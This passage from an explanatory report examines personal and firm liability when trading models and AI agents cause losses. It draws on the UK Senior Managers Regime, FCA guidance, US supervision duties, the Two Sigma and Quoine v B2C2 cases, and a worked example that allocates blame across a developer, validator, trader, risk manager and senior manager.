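| The firm's liability to clients and counterparties | Client or trading partner | The firm broke a contract or duty | Compensation |
| Personal regulatory liability | Regulator | The person's own misconduct or failure | Fine, ban |
| Internal discipline or pay | Employer | Whatever the contract and the firm's policies require | Lost bonus, dismissal |

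One event can lead to all four or to only one. Knight Capital paid a regulator $12 million, while JPMorgan's board halved its chief executive's pay for 2012 after the London Whale losses. A trader who loses $4 million while staying within every limit may lose a bonus without having broken any rule, whereas taking an unauthorised position breaks a rule even if it makes $4 million.

### The Senior Managers Regime

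British financial firms must assign responsibility for each main part of the business to a named senior manager, whom the regulator approves. A formal Statement of Responsibilities records what each manager answers for. By law, a regulator can penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach if it proves that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in question;
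- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The "reasonable steps" condition keeps the regime from punishing managers simply because something went wrong. If no sensible testing would have found the fault, the firm may have broken a rule even though its head of trading did nothing wrong.

A manager who relies on a supplier's word may still be held responsible if the system fails. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. It found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A head of trading who buys a model from a supplier is in a similar position, although the TSB case did not involve trading models.

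It isn't always obvious which manager answers for a trading model. The regulators told a parliamentary inquiry that firms don't need a new senior role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says many firms will therefore probably focus on the head of operations, who normally looks after technology. A head of operations can reasonably answer for a failed server, but doesn't decide what a regime model may buy or how large the VaR limit should be. The firm would do better to make the head of trading answer for how the desk uses the model, and the chief risk officer for its validation and limits.

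The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills wrote for the FCA and published in July 2026, finds that the regime works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or decide whether to follow its recommendations. Oversight gets harder when people only approve actions that AI has prepared. When they only monitor a system that acts by itself, a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

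Even so, the review holds that firms and individuals remain accountable when they cannot directly control parts of a model's behaviour. No participating firm asked for a different accountability model, though many wanted to know what "reasonable steps" means for autonomous AI. The review recommends that the FCA clarify this and monitor how quickly firms hand over decisions. It covers retail finance and considers wholesale markets only where they affect retail customers, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. The regime also covers trading firms, so the analysis is still useful to them, but the review did not test it on a trading desk.

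### What the FCA counts as good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. The examples create no new rules. Many concern the treatment of consumers, but several would apply equally to a trading desk.

The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their part of the business from the design stage onward. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what their staff tell them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Risk, compliance and audit staff need the expertise to question a system and the authority to intervene. The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents.

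Some of the poor examples would make it hard to tell afterwards who was responsible. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and rules added later still left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation (National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*).

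The FCA also warns against relying too heavily on human review. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that a reviewer who approves everything gives a firm false comfort while the fault in the model remains. If people keep having to catch the same error, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. Firms' incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers (2026). Near-misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone has lost money and has a reason to hide it.

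Lawyers had been asking for more than examples. In January, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. Rundle (2026) argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the October publication does little to clarify what the FCA expects. This criticism seems fair for the hardest cases. The examples show managers that approving a system without documentation is risky, but not how much testing of an autonomous agent would be enough. But a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and some firms would do only what it required.

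### American supervision and the EU AI Act

American law has no general equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime and relies more on a duty to supervise people. Under the Investment Advisers Act, the SEC can penalise an adviser, or an individual supervisor, for failing reasonably to supervise someone who breaks securities law. Supervisors have a defence if the firm had procedures that should have prevented and detected the violation, they followed those procedures, and they had no reason to think anyone else was ignoring them. A separate rule requires advisers to adopt written compliance policies and review them every year. Brokers have similar duties.

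A bad forecast doesn't by itself breach these duties, because a model isn't a person under supervision. The SEC has a stronger case when someone tampers with a model, or when a firm knows about a weakness and has no policy for dealing with it.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap for trading. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which means people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. But the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance for them. It doesn't include trading or market risk management, so Article 14 doesn't apply to a regime model that proposes share sales. RTS 6, the EU's standard for algorithmic trading, matters much more to a trading desk.

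The Act could reach a trading firm indirectly, because its list of high-risk uses also includes AI that evaluates employees' performance. A program that scored traders' overrides to help set their bonuses might therefore be high-risk even though the trading model was not. The 2024 Act scheduled the duties for these uses to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

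### Two Sigma: clients gained overall, and the firm still paid

Two Sigma, an American investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, uses models to choose investments. By March 2019, its employees had recognised weaknesses in some of those models that could harm clients' returns. According to the SEC, the firm did not address the weaknesses until August 2023.

Employees had warned senior management about weaknesses in access to the models. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes to the models' parameters, the settings that determine their output. The changes materially affected 14 live trading models, all built by that employee or by people who reported to him. As a result, some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million (Carlton Fields' *Builder of investment models deviates from blueprint*).

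Clients as a group were therefore at least $235 million better off. But a pension fund that lost $10 million gets no benefit from another client's gain, and none of the clients had agreed to let one employee redesign the strategy. The firm's controls also did nothing to ensure that the changes would produce gains, because nobody with the authority to approve them had judged them to be improvements.

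Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that two of the firm's companies agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that the firm had failed to adopt written policies to deal with the weaknesses and had failed to supervise the employee. The penalties also covered a violation of a whistleblower protection rule.

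Two Sigma's repayment and penalties came to $255 million. A control that blocked changes to a live model without a second person's approval would have cost far less. The four-year delay also made the firm's position much harder to defend. A firm that discovers a hidden flaw after a loss can argue that it acted reasonably, but Two Sigma's staff had identified the problem about two years before the unauthorised changes began.

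### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

When trading partners dispute a contract, the legal outcome often depends on what each side knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a contract that two computer programs had made at an absurd price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was responsible for about 98% of the market-making trades on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, so the program couldn't get prices from other exchanges. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether could no longer cover their loans. On 19 April the software automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

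That price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its program normally based its prices on the exchange's other orders, but used a default price when there were too few. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who programmed it, had set the default at 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. It pointed to a separate risk statement on its website, which allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the statement was not part of the contract.

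Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake that B2C2 should have known about. The court rejected this for two reasons:

- The customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, which isn't a mistake about a term of the contract, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020).
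- Boonen didn't have the necessary knowledge. He would have needed to know, or be treated as knowing, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and to have tried to take advantage of it.

The court considered Boonen's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place (WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*). If he had learned of the fault on the morning of 19 April and left the program running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost. Quoine was liable for breach of contract, though the amount of compensation was left for later proceedings.

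One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. *Algorithmic contracts* explains that he would have let a court set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Under this test, a price 250 times the market rate matters more than what Boonen was thinking when he wrote the program.

The majority's approach suited B2C2's software because the software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 himself, and the court could ask him why. If an AI agent built on a language model offered to sell at 250 times the market price, its developer would not have chosen that price and might not have imagined it. A court that looked only at the developer's knowledge would probably let the trade stand, which would reward firms for knowing little about their own agents.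 Mance's test would avoid this, but traders would be less sure that a very profitable trade was final. Courts outside Singapore may choose either approach.

A trading firm can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance when either side may cancel a trade. It should also record why its developers chose each default price, because the record could help or harm the firm in court. A record saying that a price "keeps the program running when there are no orders" is much safer than one saying that it "may catch someone out".

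### What a firm can recover from its supplier

When a firm buys a model from a supplier, the supplier may be at fault for an error. The FCA still holds the firm accountable, and it criticised firms that accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. The firm can seek compensation from the supplier, but the contract may limit how much it can recover. Suppose the fund pays $200,000 a year for a regime model, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a faulty update causes a $4 million loss, the fund can recover at most 5% of it.

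The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but they don't cover a fund's trading losses.

The fund therefore has to negotiate protection before it signs. Mondaq notes that the FCA recommends contractual rights to advance notice of model changes. The fund could also ask for a higher liability cap. A large supplier may refuse, in which case the fund should give the model less authority.

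### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control, while the system and its designers escape scrutiny. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left them to fly the plane.

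The manager who has time to examine only 10 of 60 daily proposals is in such a position. When one of the other 50 goes wrong, the approval log shows the manager's name but not the workload. Some similarly argue that holding senior managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is too burdensome. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect them to understand it, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

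The best argument for personal liability is that it gives senior people a reason to demand control. Suppose an AI agent would earn a firm $5 million a year, with a 2% yearly chance of a failure that leads to a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $1 million a year, so a firm that thinks only about profit would use it. Suppose the agent would also add $100,000 to the responsible manager's annual bonus, but the same failure would lead to a ban that cost the manager $10 million in future earnings. The manager's expected loss is $200,000 a year, twice the bonus, so the manager has a reason to refuse the agent until better testing or tighter limits bring the risk of failure below 1%. The Mills Review similarly describes personal accountability as a check on firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business.

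However, the manager can lower their personal risk without making the agent safer, by collecting enough signed reports to show that they took reasonable steps. Although some of those reports will reflect real checks, others will mainly protect the person who asked for them. Regulators can discourage this by asking what each report changed.

The argument for liability is much stronger for senior managers than for the people who approve individual trades. A head of trading can delay an agent, hire another validator or cut the number of proposals each reviewer handles. Reviewers usually can't do any of these things, and fear of liability won't give them time to read every proposal. A fair firm would hold reviewers responsible for careless work on cases they had time to examine, and hold whoever designed the job responsible for the rest.

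Even a senior manager may have little control over a model that an outside company trains and updates, but the manager can still decide whether to use it and for what. If the firm depends on the model too heavily to switch it off, someone should answer for the decision to allow that dependence.

### One loss and five people

Suppose that on 2 March a fund's regime model gives a 90% probability that the market will stay calm for the next 20 trading days. The week before, the risk manager raised the fund's VaR limit from $1.5 million to $2 million. A trader with the authority to choose positions doubles the fund's shareholding from $40 million to $80 million. At a daily volatility of 1%, the new position has a VaR of $1.86 million, within the new limit but above the old one. The market then turns turbulent, shares fall 5% and the fund loses $4 million.

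The fund would have lost $2 million on its original shares. The old limit would have allowed a position of up to $64.4 million, so another $1.22 million of the loss came from shares the trader could have bought without the higher limit. Only the remaining $0.78 million depended on the higher limit. These figures show how much each decision contributed to the loss, but not whether anyone made a bad decision.

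Suppose the extra $40 million of shares would have been expected to gain 0.8% in a calm market and lose 5% in a turbulent one. With a 10% probability of turbulence, the expected profit in millions was

0.9 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.088

or $88,000. On these figures, buying was a reasonable bet that should lose money one time in ten. If the true probability of turbulence was 25%, the expected result was a loss of $260,000. The investigation therefore has to establish whether the model's 90% deserved to be believed.

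One wrong forecast can't settle that. Suppose the fund had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was overconfident, so that its "90% calm" really meant 75%. After this failure, Bayes's rule raises that chance to about 38%:

0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.38

That is a good reason to investigate, but overconfidence is still the less likely explanation. Past forecasts provide better evidence. Suppose the model had earlier given about a 90% chance of calm for each of 50 separate 20-day periods. If 6 of them turned out turbulent, the record would fit a calibrated model. With a calibrated model, 13 or more would be turbulent only about once in 1,000 such records.

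The fund approved this model for proposing share sales, but not for buying or setting limits. The trader and the risk manager may therefore have misused the label even if the forecast was sound. The records can show what each person did with the information available at the time.

| Person | Answers for | Main record | Evidence of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Building the model as approved and reporting changes | Change log; the approved version, rerun on the data of 2 March | The approved version gives 75%, and nobody authorised the change that raised it to 90% |
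| Validator | Testing the model competently and reporting weaknesses | Validation report and test results | The report claims good calibration, but nobody tested the high-confidence forecasts |
| Trader | Staying within authority and using the model only as approved | Order record, with a reason written before the trade | The only reason given for buying is "model 90% calm" |
| Risk manager | Having sound grounds for the higher limit | Request, analysis and approval of the increase | The increase relied on the label, or the required approval is missing |
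| Senior manager | Maintaining a reasonable system and acting on warnings | Reports received, questions asked and actions taken | A January report showed traders using the label to buy, and the manager did nothing |

Each record can also show that someone wasn't at fault. If the validator warned that a 90% forecast really meant a 75% chance and the model committee approved the model anyway, the committee, not the validator, answers for that choice. If the trader's note gives an independent reason for buying, such as low share prices after good company results, the trader made a permitted investment that lost money. If the approved version of the model also gives 90%, the developer's changes didn't cause the forecast.

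If every record is in order, the fund's clients have lost $4 million to a risk they agreed to take, and nobody owes them compensation. The firm may still decide that the trader's judgement was poor and reduce the bonus, but it should first compare this trade with the trader's other decisions.

Now suppose the trader's note cites only the model, and the senior manager ignored the January warning. The firm can discipline both for breaking its own policy. The clients may have a claim if the fund promised them it would use its models only as approved. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a regulator would still have to prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, because a breach of internal policy isn't automatically a regulatory breach.

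These records are useful only if the firm makes them at the time of the decision, with timestamps that nobody can alter. For a conventional model, the firm has to keep the data, settings and code so it can repeat the calculation. A language model's answer may be impossible to reproduce, so the firm needs to save the original prompt, the documents the model received, its reply and its version number.

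If shares had risen 5% instead, the fund would have made $4 million and probably nobody would have opened the change log. An unauthorised change would have been just as serious, as it was at Two Sigma. The fund could catch such changes by reviewing a random sample of its profitable trades every quarter, with the same records and questions it would use after a loss.
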